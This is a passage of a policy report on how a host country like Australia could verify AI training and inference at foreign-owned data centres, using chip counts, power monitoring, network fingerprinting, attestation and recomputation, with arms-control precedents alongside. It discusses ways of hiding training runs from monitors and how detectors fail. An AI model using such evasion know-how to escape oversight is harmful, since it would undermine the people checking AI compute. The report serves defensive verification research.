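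| Host's main leverage | Permits, courts and electricity | Electricity and the agreement itself | Electricity, land and money |

### The comparison with Pine Gap

Egan offers Pine Gap as a model for hosting compute. The base is a useful test of how much control a host can obtain, because Australia has an official policy for it.

Marles (2023) explained this policy, called "full knowledge and concurrence", to Parliament in *Securing Australia's Sovereignty*. Full knowledge means that Australia has a detailed understanding of any capability or activity on its territory or using its assets. Concurrence means that Australia approves of the capability's presence in support of shared goals. Australia does not necessarily approve each task, but the United States consults it about new purposes and significant changes to existing ones. Marles said that the two countries put this into practice partly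 by sharing data and working together, and that half the personnel at Pine Gap were Australian, as was the deputy chief.

Critics say these figures overstate Australia's role. Declassified Australia's *The Myth of a 'Joint' Pine Gap* (2026), an article from a campaigning outlet, notes that the chief is always American and that most requests for intelligence come from Washington and US military commands. Using estimates about ten years old, it says around 50 of the roughly 180 people who do the base's intelligence work are Australian government staff. Many of the other Australians at the base are guards, cooks, cleaners or maintenance workers. During the 1973 Arab-Israeli war, the United States put Pine Gap on nuclear alert without telling the Australian prime minister, Gough Whitlam.

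The 1973 episode is poor evidence of how the base works today, because Hawke's government later formulated the modern policy and, in 1988, created the post of Australian deputy chief. More recent conduct is hard to judge from outside. The Guardian reported that after the United States bombed Iran in June 2025, ministers refused to say whether Pine Gap had played a part. They may have known and kept it secret, but the public cannot check.

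The comparison partly supports Egan. Australians work throughout most of the base and receive valuable intelligence, and even Declassified Australia accepts that their access is substantial. But they gained this position slowly. Australians got the post of deputy chief 22 years after the two governments agreed to build the base. A data centre's owner could move to another country when it next replaced its chips, long before the host had gained a similar role.

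Pine Gap also rests on an agreement with the US government, while a compute-for-access contract would bind only a company. Australian government staff would work shifts in Anthropic's control room only if the contract provided for it. On these points, a commercial data centre would initially give Australia less influence than Pine Gap does.

Australia could still borrow the policy's terms. An operator would describe what its site could do, the government would approve the site's purposes, and the operator would need new approval for changes such as converting an inference site to training. Officials would not have to approve every computing job. Marles's policy covers the military and intelligence activities of foreign governments, so Australia would need new rules or contracts to apply its terms to ordinary commercial training.

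### Data centres as military targets

Pine Gap also shows that hosting an ally's facilities can endanger the host. Declassified Australia reports that Paul Dibb, a former defence official who was responsible for the base, believes it would be China's most urgent nuclear target in Australia. Until 2026, commercial data centres had not seemed to carry this kind of risk.

On 1 March, after the United States and Israel had attacked Iran, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the Emirates. Another strike landed near an Amazon site in Bahrain and damaged it, according to Fortune's *Iran's revenge drones damage data centers for Amazon Web Services* (2026). Amazon divides its Emirati region into three "availability zones" so that customers can switch to another if one fails. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers* reports that two went offline. The Uptime Institute,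 a data centre research body, calls the strikes the first confirmed military attack on a hyperscale cloud provider.

The strikes disrupted about 60 Amazon services, according to The Record's *Iranian drone strikes hit Amazon data centers in Gulf, disrupting cloud services*. Banking and payments were among the services affected, according to *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026). Ten days later, Amazon still had not fully restored service.

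Iran's Revolutionary Guard said it had targeted the Bahrain site because of the US military's work there, according to *Iranian Drone Strikes Disrupt AWS Data Centers in UAE and Bahrain* (2026). The US military uses Amazon's cloud, including to run an unclassified version of Claude, but it has not disclosed whether the attacks affected it, according to *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE*. If the Guard was telling the truth, people in Bahrain lost everyday services because a foreign military was using the same building.

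Walker asked Egan whether gigawatt sites in Australia would become targets too. She answered that Pine Gap already is one, so Australia would not be taking on a new kind of risk. She also suggested building a training site as several clusters joined by fast links, with about ten kilometres of solar panels between clusters. She didn't expect this to add much to the cost.

Dispersal would make it harder to destroy a whole site with one strike. The Pine Gap point is less reassuring, because a data centre in Queensland would endanger different people and give an enemy another reason to attack. Distance protects Australia from short-range drone attacks like those the Gulf suffered, but not from long-range missiles or sabotage.

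Much of the remaining risk depends on who uses the site. A cluster that serves only civilian customers is a less obvious target than one that helps a foreign military choose targets. The Australian government would need to know which kind it was hosting, and it already has a basis for asking, because "full knowledge" extends to foreign military activity anywhere in Australia.

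## What a host could verify inside a data centre

A contract could give a host government the right to "full knowledge" of a foreign company's data centre, and the government might still not know what the chips were doing. An official who walked through the building would see the same racks and cables whether the company was training a new model or answering customers' questions. To learn more, the government has to count, measure or recalculate something.

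### Four tasks

*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper from July 2025, divides verification into four tasks:

1. Confirm that declared work happened as claimed. If an operator reports that a certain model produced a set of answers, inspectors check that this model really produced them.
2. Confirm that declared models, data and test results have the properties the rules require, such as a passing score on a safety test.
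3. Confirm that known data centres did no large-scale work beyond what they declared.
4. Confirm that nobody has a hidden data centre, or a large scattered collection of chips that could do the same job.

Work counts as large-scale if it would occupy thousands of high-end AI chips for several months. A company that wanted to break the rules would look for the check that inspectors do worst, so the system is about as strong as its weakest check. For example, excellent safety tests achieve little if the company can train a second model without declaring it.

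A host can check declared work, model properties and known sites on its own soil without help from another state, if its laws or contracts require the company to cooperate. The main exception is a training run that spans several countries. If a developer trained one model on linked clusters in Queensland and Texas, Australian inspectors could account for every chip in Queensland and still see only part of the run.

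A single host can search only its own territory, so most hidden sites are out of its reach. This doesn't affect enforcement of a permit near Brisbane, but it is a serious limitation for a government that wants to protect its people from a dangerous model trained abroad.

### How accurate the accounting must be

Suppose a site has 100,000 chips, each of which can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second but averages 40 per cent of that rate. The site would then perform 4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second, or about 3.1 × 10²⁶ in 90 days. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. A training run using the whole site would pass that threshold in about three days.

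If inspectors can account for 95 per cent of the work, the other 5 per cent is equivalent to 5,000 chips, which would pass 10²⁵ operations in about 58 days. The table also shows the lower limit of 10²⁴ operations in the MIRI treaty draft.

| Share of work unaccounted for | Equivalent number of chips | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations | Time to reach 10²⁵ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days |
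| 5% | 5,000 | 6 days | 58 days |
| 1% | 1,000 | 29 days | 289 days |
| 0.1% | 100 | 289 days | 8 years |

To rule out a hidden training run of 10²⁵ operations over 90 days, inspectors would have to account for about 97 per cent of the site's work. A developer can save a half-trained model and continue later, so small gaps add up, and ruling out the same run over a year would mean accounting for more than 99 per cent. Lowering the limit to 10²⁴ operations would raise the 90-day requirement to about 99.7 per cent.

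A higher limit is much easier to check. The whole site would need 289 days to perform 10²⁷ operations, and 5 per cent of it would need almost 16 years. A host that wanted to catch only the largest training runs could therefore use fairly crude methods. But developers need less computing each year to reach a given level of ability, so a limit that is easy to check today would let through increasingly capable models.

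### Counting the chips

Physical inspection could begin immediately, according to Scher and Thiergart. The operator gives the regulator a list of every AI chip on the site, with serial numbers. Inspectors pick a random sample from the list, find those chips in the racks and compare the numbers. They also look for equipment that is not on the list. Between visits, security cameras and seals show whether anyone has moved chips out.

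Random sampling keeps this manageable. If 1 per cent of the 100,000 listed chips had gone missing, a sample of 300 would have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one missing chip. In the Center for Humane Technology podcast interview *We Need AI Treaties. This is How We Get Them*, Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that about 10,000 random inspections a year would give 90 per cent confidence that the world's roughly 20 million AI chips were in their expected places. By comparison, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons, carries out about 3,000 inspections a year.

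The operator has to open the building and keep its list of chips up to date as some fail and new ones arrive. It does not have to reveal anything about its models. The government learns the maximum amount of computing the site could do, but not how the company used it.

Interviews with staff can fill some of that gap. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* rates interviews and whistleblower programmes as simple and well-established, though their reliability depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. A host can easily interview technicians, but they know about cables and cooling, and many of the people who know what a training run is for probably work at the developer's headquarters.

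Counting chips at declared sites does not detect chips at undeclared ones. Egan, who took part in the same interview as Fist, pointed to Iraq, which had a secret nuclear weapons programme although it belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The IAEA missed the programme because it was inspecting only the sites Iraq had declared. It later gained stronger powers to look elsewhere. Large data centres are still easy to find from space, but Egan thinks the Emirates may start building them underground because of the military threat in the region.

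Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips from the factory to searching for secret buildings, because a developer could link several small sites to act as one. A host could contribute its import records, but a complete trail would also require sales records from chip makers and cooperation from every country the chips passed through.

### Measuring electricity

A site's electricity use shows roughly how busy it is, and a host can usually get that figure from the grid company. Sensors closer to the chips can also help distinguish training from inference, because the two draw current in different patterns. Inspectors can compare those patterns with what the operator has declared.

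*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested this on one Nvidia H200 chip hosted by Amodo, Milton's company in Sheffield. Kimpson clamped a probe around the chip's power supply and recorded 23.4 hours of idling, inference and training. He fitted a statistical model only to recordings of permitted work, so that it would flag anything unfamiliar. On the test day, the model detected all 188 episodes of training that he had hidden among inference, with a median delay of three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

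This result is better than it looks, because the model had not been given any examples of training. Kimpson describes two other studies from 2026 that taught software to recognise training from labelled examples. The software was 97 per cent accurate in one study and 98 per cent in the other under ordinary conditions. In one study, detection fell to 43 per cent against a disguise the software had not learned. In the other, it fell to between 48 and 88 per cent, but adding a second test raised it to at least 98 per cent.

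Detecting hidden training runs would be much harder at a real site. Kimpson used a single chip and a model with 168 million parameters, tiny by current standards. One false alarm per chip every 8.8 hours would mean about 270,000 a day at a site with 100,000 chips. A regulator would have to combine readings from many chips or set a stricter alarm threshold. It is not yet clear how many hidden training runs it would then miss.

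The method also needs an honest recording of permitted work to compare against. When Kimpson left some permitted work out of the recording, the monitor often raised constant alarms, which at least exposed the mistake. With other faults in the recording, the monitor missed training and gave no warning. Inspectors would therefore have to supervise the recording themselves, with access to the operator's machines while it was made.

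A host could also use electricity readings to estimate how many operations the chips performed and compare the total with the declared work. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* expects significant error margins. Even a small error is serious in the example above, where the difference between 40 and 38 per cent utilisation is 5 per cent of the site's work, enough for a run of 10²⁵ operations in 58 days. Power readings alone are therefore more useful for detecting a large violation than for ruling out a small one.

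### Limiting and recording network traffic

Chips that train a model together have to exchange far more data than chips that answer separate requests. Scher and Thiergart suggest using this difference to stop an inference site from training large models. An operator might connect 128 chips to one another with fast links but give the group only a slow connection to everything else. The slow connection could carry text to and from users but not the data that groups must exchange during a large training run.

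Scher and Thiergart think this would need only minor changes to existing equipment. Inspectors would have to visit and check for new cables, but they would not need to see any code. It is probably the most attractive technical method for a host whose permit allows only inference, because wiring is easier to check than software. It would be useless at a site the government had approved for training.

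Inspectors can also record what passes through the network. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, describe a device that would sit on every connection between a cluster and the outside world. It works in four steps:

1. The device calculates a fingerprint of everything that enters or leaves.
2. The inspectors receive only the fingerprints, and the operator keeps the data.
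3. Later, the inspectors choose some fingerprints at random, and the operator has to produce the matching data.
4. A separate secure facility checks whether the declared work really produced that data.

If one record in a thousand were false, 3,200 random checks would have a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one. The operator would have to store all the traffic for as long as the rules required and let inspectors confirm that no other connection existed.

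The device makes it hard to get the results of undeclared work out of the building, but it does not directly detect work whose results stay inside. It also does not help find hidden data centres. Cankaya and colleagues have specified the device but not built it. They expect that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration version in a few months.

### Attestation

With attestation, a chip produces a signed statement about what it is or what software it is running, whereas sensors and network devices observe the chip from outside. The manufacturer puts a secret number into each chip at the factory. When the machine starts, it loads approved system software, calculates a fingerprint of what it has loaded, and signs the fingerprint with a key that depends on the secret. An inspector checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of the software the operator declared.

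In principle, a chip could certify that a particular model produced a particular answer, or that a training run used particular code and data. This could give more precise evidence than any other method. The operator has to switch the feature on and tell inspectors which fingerprints to expect, but can keep the model itself secret.

Egan says that chips already on sale let a willing user prove that they ran a particular job. Proving that they ran nothing else is much harder, because the operator might not produce a statement for every job. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* outlines a way to ensure that every job is recorded, but it would require security features that nobody could switch off unnoticed.

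*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (April 2026) concluded that the protected mode on current AI chips suited checks on a single chip but could not yet cover a frontier training run across thousands of them. Nvidia had said that a later generation would support larger groups of chips.

Security is the other weakness. The RAND paper cites an Intel report that counted 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 across Intel's version of the technology and that of its rival, AMD. Software updates can fix some flaws, but a hardware fault usually lasts as long as the chip. Replacing 100,000 chips at $30,000 each would cost $3 billion. A host could reasonably use attestation against a company that has a reputation to protect, but should not yet rely on it against a foreign intelligence service.

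### Who holds the keys

An Australian official who accepts an attestation also trusts the company that made the chip. That company created the secret, and it normally approves the system software. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) describes this reliance as the trade-off for a fast method. In most data centres, that company would be Nvidia, which designs about 90 per cent of the world's AI chips by Fist's estimate.

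The cloud provider may hold keys too. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) examines how a customer could confirm that its work was running inside a particular trusted facility, and its method relies on the provider to certify the keys. This reliance is reasonable for a customer who has chosen the provider, but awkward for a regulator that is inspecting the provider.

The host can do some of the checking itself. *Double Blind Evals* (2026) proposes confidential safety audits in which each participant checks the signed measurements, so none has to accept another's verdict or depend on a central service. This removes one intermediary, but everyone still has to trust the manufacturer. The RAND paper suggests that a manufacturer might transfer the power to approve system software to a chosen verifier. Nvidia would have little reason to do this for one middle power, though it might for a large group of customers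 or governments.

Trusting Nvidia may be an acceptable risk for Australia most of the time, but it would be a poor basis for settling a dispute with the US government, because Nvidia has to obey American law.

### Location checks and the Chip Security Act

The same keys can help an exporting country track its chips. A server sends a message to a chip, which signs a reply, and the server measures how long the exchange takes. Nothing travels faster than light, so if the reply arrives within a thousandth of a second, the chip must be within 150 kilometres of the server. Several servers in different places can narrow the location further. Scher and Thiergart point out that the method works only while the chip's key stays secret. Fist says that Nvidia has implemented the technique and that other companies are beginning to sell it as a service.

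The American government wants these checks mainly to stop smuggling to China. Australia already knows where the Brisbane campus is, so it learns very little from a message confirming that the chips are still there. The data would be more useful if they revealed chips that nobody had registered with the Australian government, but Australia would first have to get access to the data.

A host could still benefit indirectly from chips with features such as location checks. Fist proposes that the US government approve exports of these chips to more countries, because the risk of smuggling would be lower.

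The Chip Security Act would make some form of checking compulsory. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that a House committee passed in March 2026. That version would give the Commerce Department up to a year after the law takes effect to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced chips that are sent abroad or change hands within a foreign country. Commerce could choose location messages or periodic inspections at the chips' destination. Rehman objects that "periodic" does not mean random, and that a company could prepare for a visit it expected.

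The Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group that includes Nvidia, publicly called the requirements "potentially infeasible" in March. But Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had said to him in private that they could meet the requirements, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026). Nvidia did not respond to the magazine.

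The bill is now close to becoming law. On 3 December, Senator Tim Scott gave the last approval congressional leaders needed to attach it and two other chip bills to the annual defence bill, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). The defence bill that followed includes language from the act, according to *New defence bill pushed in US with fresh China chip restrictions* (Hindustan Times, 2026), published on 9 December. Congress had not yet passed the defence bill by then, but it has passed one every year for more than half a century.

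If the US Department of Commerce chose to use inspections, its auditors might soon want to count chips in Queensland. The Australian government could offer to join the inspections and keep a copy of the results, which would give it a basic inventory of the chips at little cost.

### Recomputing samples of declared work

Inspectors can reduce their dependence on the chip maker by repeating some of the work elsewhere. For inference, the operator keeps a record of each request, the reply, the model version and the technical settings. It gives the inspectors fingerprints of these records, which would reveal any later changes. The inspectors choose a few records at random, rerun the requests on the same model and check whether the replies match.

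Until recently, inspectors would have had to accept an approximate match. Computers round numbers as they calculate, and different chips or software add them in different orders, so two honest runs of the same computation can give slightly different results. A dishonest operator might hide other work behind these differences.

Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, found that differences between runs are mostly predictable. Repeated runs gave identical results down to the last bit when they used the same type of chip, the same software and the same number of requests processed together. Cankaya also wrote a program that reproduced the exact rounding of several Nvidia chips on an ordinary processor, so inspectors would not need identical hardware. A few methods of compressing a model still gave randomly varying results.

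The operator would also have to record how many requests were in the batch at each step, which adds almost no overhead, and make the model's weights available for the check. An inspector could imitate the chips for only a small sample, because imitation takes roughly 10,000 times as much computing as the original work, according to one expert interviewed for the RAND paper.

To check a training run, inspectors can start from a copy of the model that the developer saved during training, repeat a short stretch with the declared data, and see whether the result is close to the next saved copy. RAND researchers warn that a match does not always prove that the operator did the declared work, and that finding better tests for false records is still an open problem.

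In theory, the operator could supply a mathematical proof that a certain model gave a certain answer, and anyone could check it without repeating the calculation or seeing the model. Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026) say in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* that existing systems can take hundreds of seconds per query for a model with billions of parameters. They propose checking random parts of the calculation instead, which takes much less computation but gives a weaker guarantee.

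Whichever version a host chooses, recomputing tests only the work the operator declared. An operator could report its inference truthfully and leave a training run out of the records. The host would also need a chip count and measurements of power or traffic to show that little capacity was left for undeclared work.

### A jointly trusted facility

Recomputing the work or testing a model usually requires its weights, which a developer will not want to hand to a government. A jointly trusted facility would let inspectors use the weights without taking them away. The government would supply and secure the computers so it could trust the results. The developer would control every outside connection so it could be sure nothing leaked. The weights and the government's secret test questions would go in, and only a short answer such as "pass" or "fail" would come out.

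This is well suited to confirming that a model has the properties a rule requires, and would also let a host check that the model serving its citizens is the one its safety institute tested. The weights of a model that runs in Queensland are already in Australia, so using a small facility on the same campus would avoid sending them abroad, though the developer might still need American permission to let officials use them.

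Scher and Thiergart call building a facility that rival states would trust "a tall order". A host and a company can settle for less, since the host's laws already protect trade secrets and the company has chosen to operate there. The UK AI Security Institute has piloted confidential safety tests with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software. The pilot used the protected mode on existing chips instead of a separate building, so it also depended on the chip makers' security.

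### How soon the methods could be ready

*Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford-led report, says states cannot yet verify compliance with data-centre rules. It expects them to be able to within a few years, but its firm conclusion that they could assumes five years of serious effort.

The forecast makes four deliberately pessimistic assumptions: developers can spread training over many small sites with little loss of efficiency, algorithms improve quickly and so reduce the computing needed, armies and intelligence agencies use AI for secret work, and a treaty might have to cover that work too. A host with one large commercial site faces an easier problem in almost every respect, so it should be able to verify compliance with its own rules sooner.

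The optimistic part of the forecast depends on governments deciding to pay for the equipment and install it. If they do not, AI computing will stay largely unverifiable, according to the report. The forecast also relies on designs that engineers had mostly not built, so trials could still reveal serious problems.

The verification effort has been very small so far. In August 2026, Milton estimated that about 15 engineers worldwide were working on it full-time, in fewer than a dozen projects. He thought total spending on the technology for international use had been less than £15 million and perhaps as little as £5 million, well under 1 per cent of the cost of the chips in the example above. In the interview with Egan, Fist said there were "definitely" fewer than 50 engineers in the field and that he had probably dealt with all of them, but he stressed that this was not a rigorous count.

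The two estimates are compatible, because Milton counted only full-time engineers while Fist included anyone thinking about the problem and working on the engineering. By either count, a government that hired ten good engineers would noticeably enlarge the field. It might struggle to recruit them, though Fist points out that thousands of people already work on related problems such as protecting chips from tampering.

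The pilots are also small. Amodo's uses a single rack, and Kimpson's experiment used one chip. No published trial described here has covered a large commercial cluster.

Equipment that sits beside the chips could be ready sooner than new features inside them. According to the Oxford report, engineers might be able to design, build and install some of it after several months of concentrated work. Fist says new features inside the chips would take at least two years even if the design were finished today, because manufacturers settle a design about a year before production and then need another year to make enough chips. But Egan expects equipment that can withstand a determined state to be well over a year away.

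The first chips at the Brisbane campus, where work should begin in 2027, will therefore probably have only the security features that manufacturers have already planned. Fist would combine such features with human inspections for a system that had to work within twelve months. He considers the existing features "extremely brittle" on their own.

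## Whether a host's tests would help a treaty

Suppose the Brisbane campus opens with a monitoring device on its network, and Australian engineers spend a year trying to hide training runs from it. The results would help Australia enforce its own permit. Before the United States and China relied on the same device in a treaty, their negotiators would want to know how often it fails, what it costs, which secrets it reveals and who has tried to defeat it.

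### What counts as evidence

A device can fail by missing a hidden training run or by raising a false alarm. If the engineers hid 59 runs and the device caught them all, they could say with 95 per cent confidence that it catches at least 95 per cent of hidden runs. To show with the same confidence that it catches at least 99 per cent, they would need 299 runs without a miss. These results would apply only to the kinds of cheating the engineers had tested.

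False alarms can do as much damage. If a treaty covered 200 sites, each checked weekly, and 1 per cent of checks raised a false alarm, inspectors would have to explain about 100 a year. Some would require a visit, and a government that kept receiving needless visits might stop cooperating.

Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, roughly estimates that the direct costs of inspecting data centres under rules on large-scale AI development would be similar to, or lower than, those states already accept for nuclear non-proliferation. The estimate excludes any loss of computing speed. Engineers at a commercial site could measure how much the verification equipment slows chips that serve real customers.

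Secrecy is harder to measure. Daley (2026) warns in *Proving the Negative* that harmless-looking reports can reveal a lot when an analyst combines them with power data, satellite images and job advertisements. Monthly totals might show how often a laboratory runs experiments, and records of broken chips might show how reliable a country's computing is. A rival could also store the reports and analyse them later with better AI. A good trial would therefore give a team of attackers several months of reports and see what they could work out. Daley cites research that measured and reduced such leaks in six limited tasks, but does not think it shows that a whole treaty system could withstand a hostile state.

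The people who build a device are poor judges of whether someone can defeat it. Daley wants the parties to agree beforehand on which kinds of cheating to test, and the testers to disclose who pays them. Other teams should then repeat the work and report a margin of error. To avoid teaching people how to cheat, he would let a panel that all parties trust keep the most sensitive attack methods secret and publish only its conclusions.

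The speed of detection also matters, because if a device finds a banned training run only after the developer has copied the finished model, the other side learns what happened too late to respond.

### A working method and a compliant state

In a trial, the engineers can count how many hidden runs the device finds because they hid the runs themselves, but under a treaty nobody outside the inspected state knows whether it has hidden any.

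Suppose the device catches 95 per cent of hidden runs where it is installed, and a country installs it at sites that hold 80 per cent of its chips. If a cheat picked chips at random, inspectors would have a 76 per cent chance of catching the run. But a sensible cheat would use the other 20 per cent of the chips, where the device could not detect the run. Tests near Brisbane could establish the device's detection rate, but not the share of chips it would cover in China or the United States.

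*Verification for International AI Governance* explains why this gap is hard to close. A state can demonstrate that it has an AI capability, but no single demonstration can prove that it lacks one. Inspectors have to build confidence from declarations, searches for anything they omit, and a count of the computing power that remains unexplained.

Treaty verification never reaches certainty. In 1988, US Secretary of State George Shultz testified about a treaty banning intermediate-range missiles. He said there was "no such thing as absolute, 100 percent verification" but argued that the treaty's layers of checks were good enough. A host's tests could better inform a similar judgement about an AI treaty.

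### The arms-control precedents

In early 1963 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was offering three on-site inspections a year to police a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. As Daley recounts, seismographs could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake. Inspections would have settled some doubtful cases but also given each side a chance to spy. The treaty signed that year banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground.

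Egan told Walker that the technology of the time had limited the agreement, and that better seismology later made the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty possible. That treaty came 33 years after the first one and has still not entered into force. Daley gives more weight to politics. A country can muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity, and opponents of a full ban assumed this would be easy. Supporters stressed how hard it was and the consequences of getting caught. Science narrowed the range of reasonable answers, but each government still had to decide how much risk to accept.

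The Joint Verification Experiment of 1988 produced results much faster. The United States and the Soviet Union had signed a treaty in 1974 that limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, but the United States doubted that it could measure Soviet explosions accurately enough and had not ratified the treaty. In the experiment, each country measured a nuclear explosion at the other's test site, one in Nevada and one in Kazakhstan, and compared the results with seismic readings. The two governments signed new verification rules in 1990, and the treaty entered into force that December. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) cites the case as evidence that adversaries can develop verification together while they compete over weapons, though in this case they had already signed the treaty they were learning to verify.

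Sweden's part in the test-ban talks is closer to what Australia might do. In 1976, on a Swedish proposal, the disarmament conference in Geneva set up a Group of Scientific Experts with members from both Cold War blocs, and Swedish scientists chaired it for the next twenty years. The group tested whether many countries could pool their seismic readings quickly enough to locate a suspicious event. It ran large international trials in 1984, 1991 and from 1995. The 1996 treaty adopted many of the group's ideas for a monitoring network, which now has more than 300 stations. Sweden had no nuclear weapons and could not have negotiated a ban between the superpowers, but it helped ensure that a tested system was ready when they wanted one.

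Britain's tests on its own territory helped to put a rule about inspections into the Chemical Weapons Convention. Between 1988 and 1990, Britain ran the mock weapons inspections that Milton gives as a model, to see whether its sensitive sites could prove their compliance without giving away secrets. It reported the results to the convention's negotiators, and the 1993 text includes "managed access", which lets a site cover equipment and limit what inspectors see. The convention also lets members demand surprise "challenge inspections" of one another, but according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, none has ever taken place, so managed access remains untried in its most demanding use.

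From 2007, Britain and Norway worked on the harder problem of how a country without nuclear weapons could confirm that another had dismantled a warhead, without learning how to build one. Their engineers designed an "information barrier", a device that measures radiation and shows only a green or red light. In a 2009 exercise, Norway played the nuclear state, Britain played the inspector, and a harmless radioactive source stood in for the weapon. The two countries reported to the 2010 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and in 2017 they held a larger exercise with Sweden and the United States. The project showed that a non-nuclear state could help design such equipment. But *Negotiating Nuclear Verification*, published by the Vienna research centre VCDNP, notes that no warheads have yet been verified under a treaty.

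In the Swedish case and the British mock inspections, diplomats were already meeting in a forum that could use the results. The warhead work had no such negotiation to inform, and it has changed no treaty in almost twenty years. An Australian AI trial would start in a similar position, because the United States and China are not negotiating limits on training. Its results might still be useful later, as Sweden's were, but a government should not expect them to start negotiations.

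Baker draws a more hopeful lesson from the nuclear record. He looks at the strongest verification system for each of three kinds of agreement: non-proliferation treaties, American-Soviet arms limits and test bans. None has had a known major failure, and together they caught the few known attempts at serious violations, though the record would not include violations that stayed perfectly hidden. Weaker early systems did fail, and every strong system grew out of a weaker one. For example, the superpowers accepted inspections of intermediate-range missiles before long-range ones.

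Baker therefore recommends starting with an incomplete system for AI that governments can extend quickly when they want to. An Australian permit with inspection rights would meet only part of this recommendation. It would give officials practice and show companies that inspections are tolerable, but it would not set a precedent for one state inspecting another.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

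An underground nuclear test shakes the ground in other countries, so Swedish scientists could study Soviet tests from Sweden without Moscow's permission. No one in Australia can detect what chips in Texas or Guizhou are computing during a training run, so a middle power like Australia needs access to chips to collect its own evidence.

This makes hosts more useful than they were in the test-ban talks, though not at every stage. *all hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, an account of an engineering workshop, says that small demonstrations built from off-the-shelf parts can come close to the equipment a treaty would need. It also warns that people easily underestimate how good the great powers are at hacking, so a device that works in a friendly demonstration might fail when one of them tries to hack it.

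*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that nuclear verification uses physical measurements that trained experts can check against objective standards. No comparable test can show in advance that an AI system will cause harm. This is a strong objection to a treaty that bans dangerous models, but a much weaker one to a treaty that limits how much computing a developer may use, because experts can count chips and cables and measure electricity.

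AI verification methods also go out of date faster than seismic ones. A given explosion produced seismic waves of the same size in 1996 as in 1976, so the seismic experts could build on old results. Results from testing the chips that Brisbane installs in 2027 may be of little use for their replacements. Limits on training can become outdated too, because some models improve by reasoning for longer when they answer, without a new training run. Daley thinks twenty years is too long for AI and calls for short rounds of testing that engineers revise as they go. A host with continuing access has an advantage because it can repeat the tests each time the operator changes its equipment.

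Private ownership creates another difficulty. The superpowers controlled the test sites in Nevada and Kazakhstan, and Britain chose its own sites for the mock inspections. The computers near Brisbane will be controlled by an American company, which has trade secrets to protect and a government to answer to. In the 1990s American drug companies lobbied against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention because they feared for their trade secrets, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. Their lobbying contributed to the failure of talks on verification, as did disputes over biodefence and export controls. The convention still has no formal verification system, and states have violated it.

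A host could contribute the most on the question of ownership. Laboratory tests can show that a monitoring device should protect trade secrets, but only use at a working site can show that a company and its customers are willing to accept it. If a frontier developer ran its business under such monitoring for a year and lost nothing, other companies would find it harder to argue that monitoring is impossible. Negotiators would also need to know if the developer found a serious leak.

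No trial can address the last difference. Some nuclear treaties worked partly because each side accepted that the other could destroy it and that neither would pull ahead. Daley doubts that AI offers the same basis for restraint. A country that expects a permanent advantage from winning the race has little reason to let anyone monitor it, even if the monitoring equipment is perfect.

### Whether China would accept an ally's results

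Australia belongs to the Five Eyes, an intelligence-sharing group with the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand. Walker suggested to Egan that Australia is therefore not neutral, which makes it a poor candidate to host computing used for treaty verification.

Washington's treatment of its closest allies this year supports his objection. The Trump administration asked OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers not to give Britain's AI Security Institute new models before release. It then reversed the decision, according to a Telegraph story cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). A Chinese official could fairly conclude that an allied institute tests American systems only when Washington allows it, and might also wonder whether Australia would publish a result that embarrassed the company behind its largest data centre.

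Egan answered that if many countries test the same design, nobody has to take Australia's word for it. She also thinks research from outside the two superpowers would be easier for both to accept, and that Australia is well placed to do some of it because it is a close American ally and an important partner of China.

The best support for her view comes from Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*. They judge verification to be one of the safer subjects for rivals to study together, because a better way to prove how much computing a training run used does not make the model more capable. Joint work could also build trust in the finished method. The main dangers they see are that engineers might learn about weaknesses in a rival's hardware, or might plant a hidden flaw that later lets their own government fake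 compliance. They suggest developing the equipment in the open and paying large rewards to anyone who finds a flaw.

They also point out that rivals could restrict many checks to information both sides already have, so that neither gains an advantage in AI. They compare this to the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries fly unarmed observation aircraft over one another, carrying only certified sensors with an agreed resolution. The observed country can inspect the plane before takeoff or supply one of its own. Because each side can check the equipment, neither has to trust the other's intentions.

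Egan's reply works better for some equipment than for others. Even if fifty countries had tested a design, inspectors would still need to confirm that the device in the rack matched it. *Verification for International AI Governance* says nobody can examine the whole structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it, so a security feature inside an Nvidia chip would still require trust in Nvidia. A simpler device on the network would be easier to accept, because rival states could make it together in an older chip factory.

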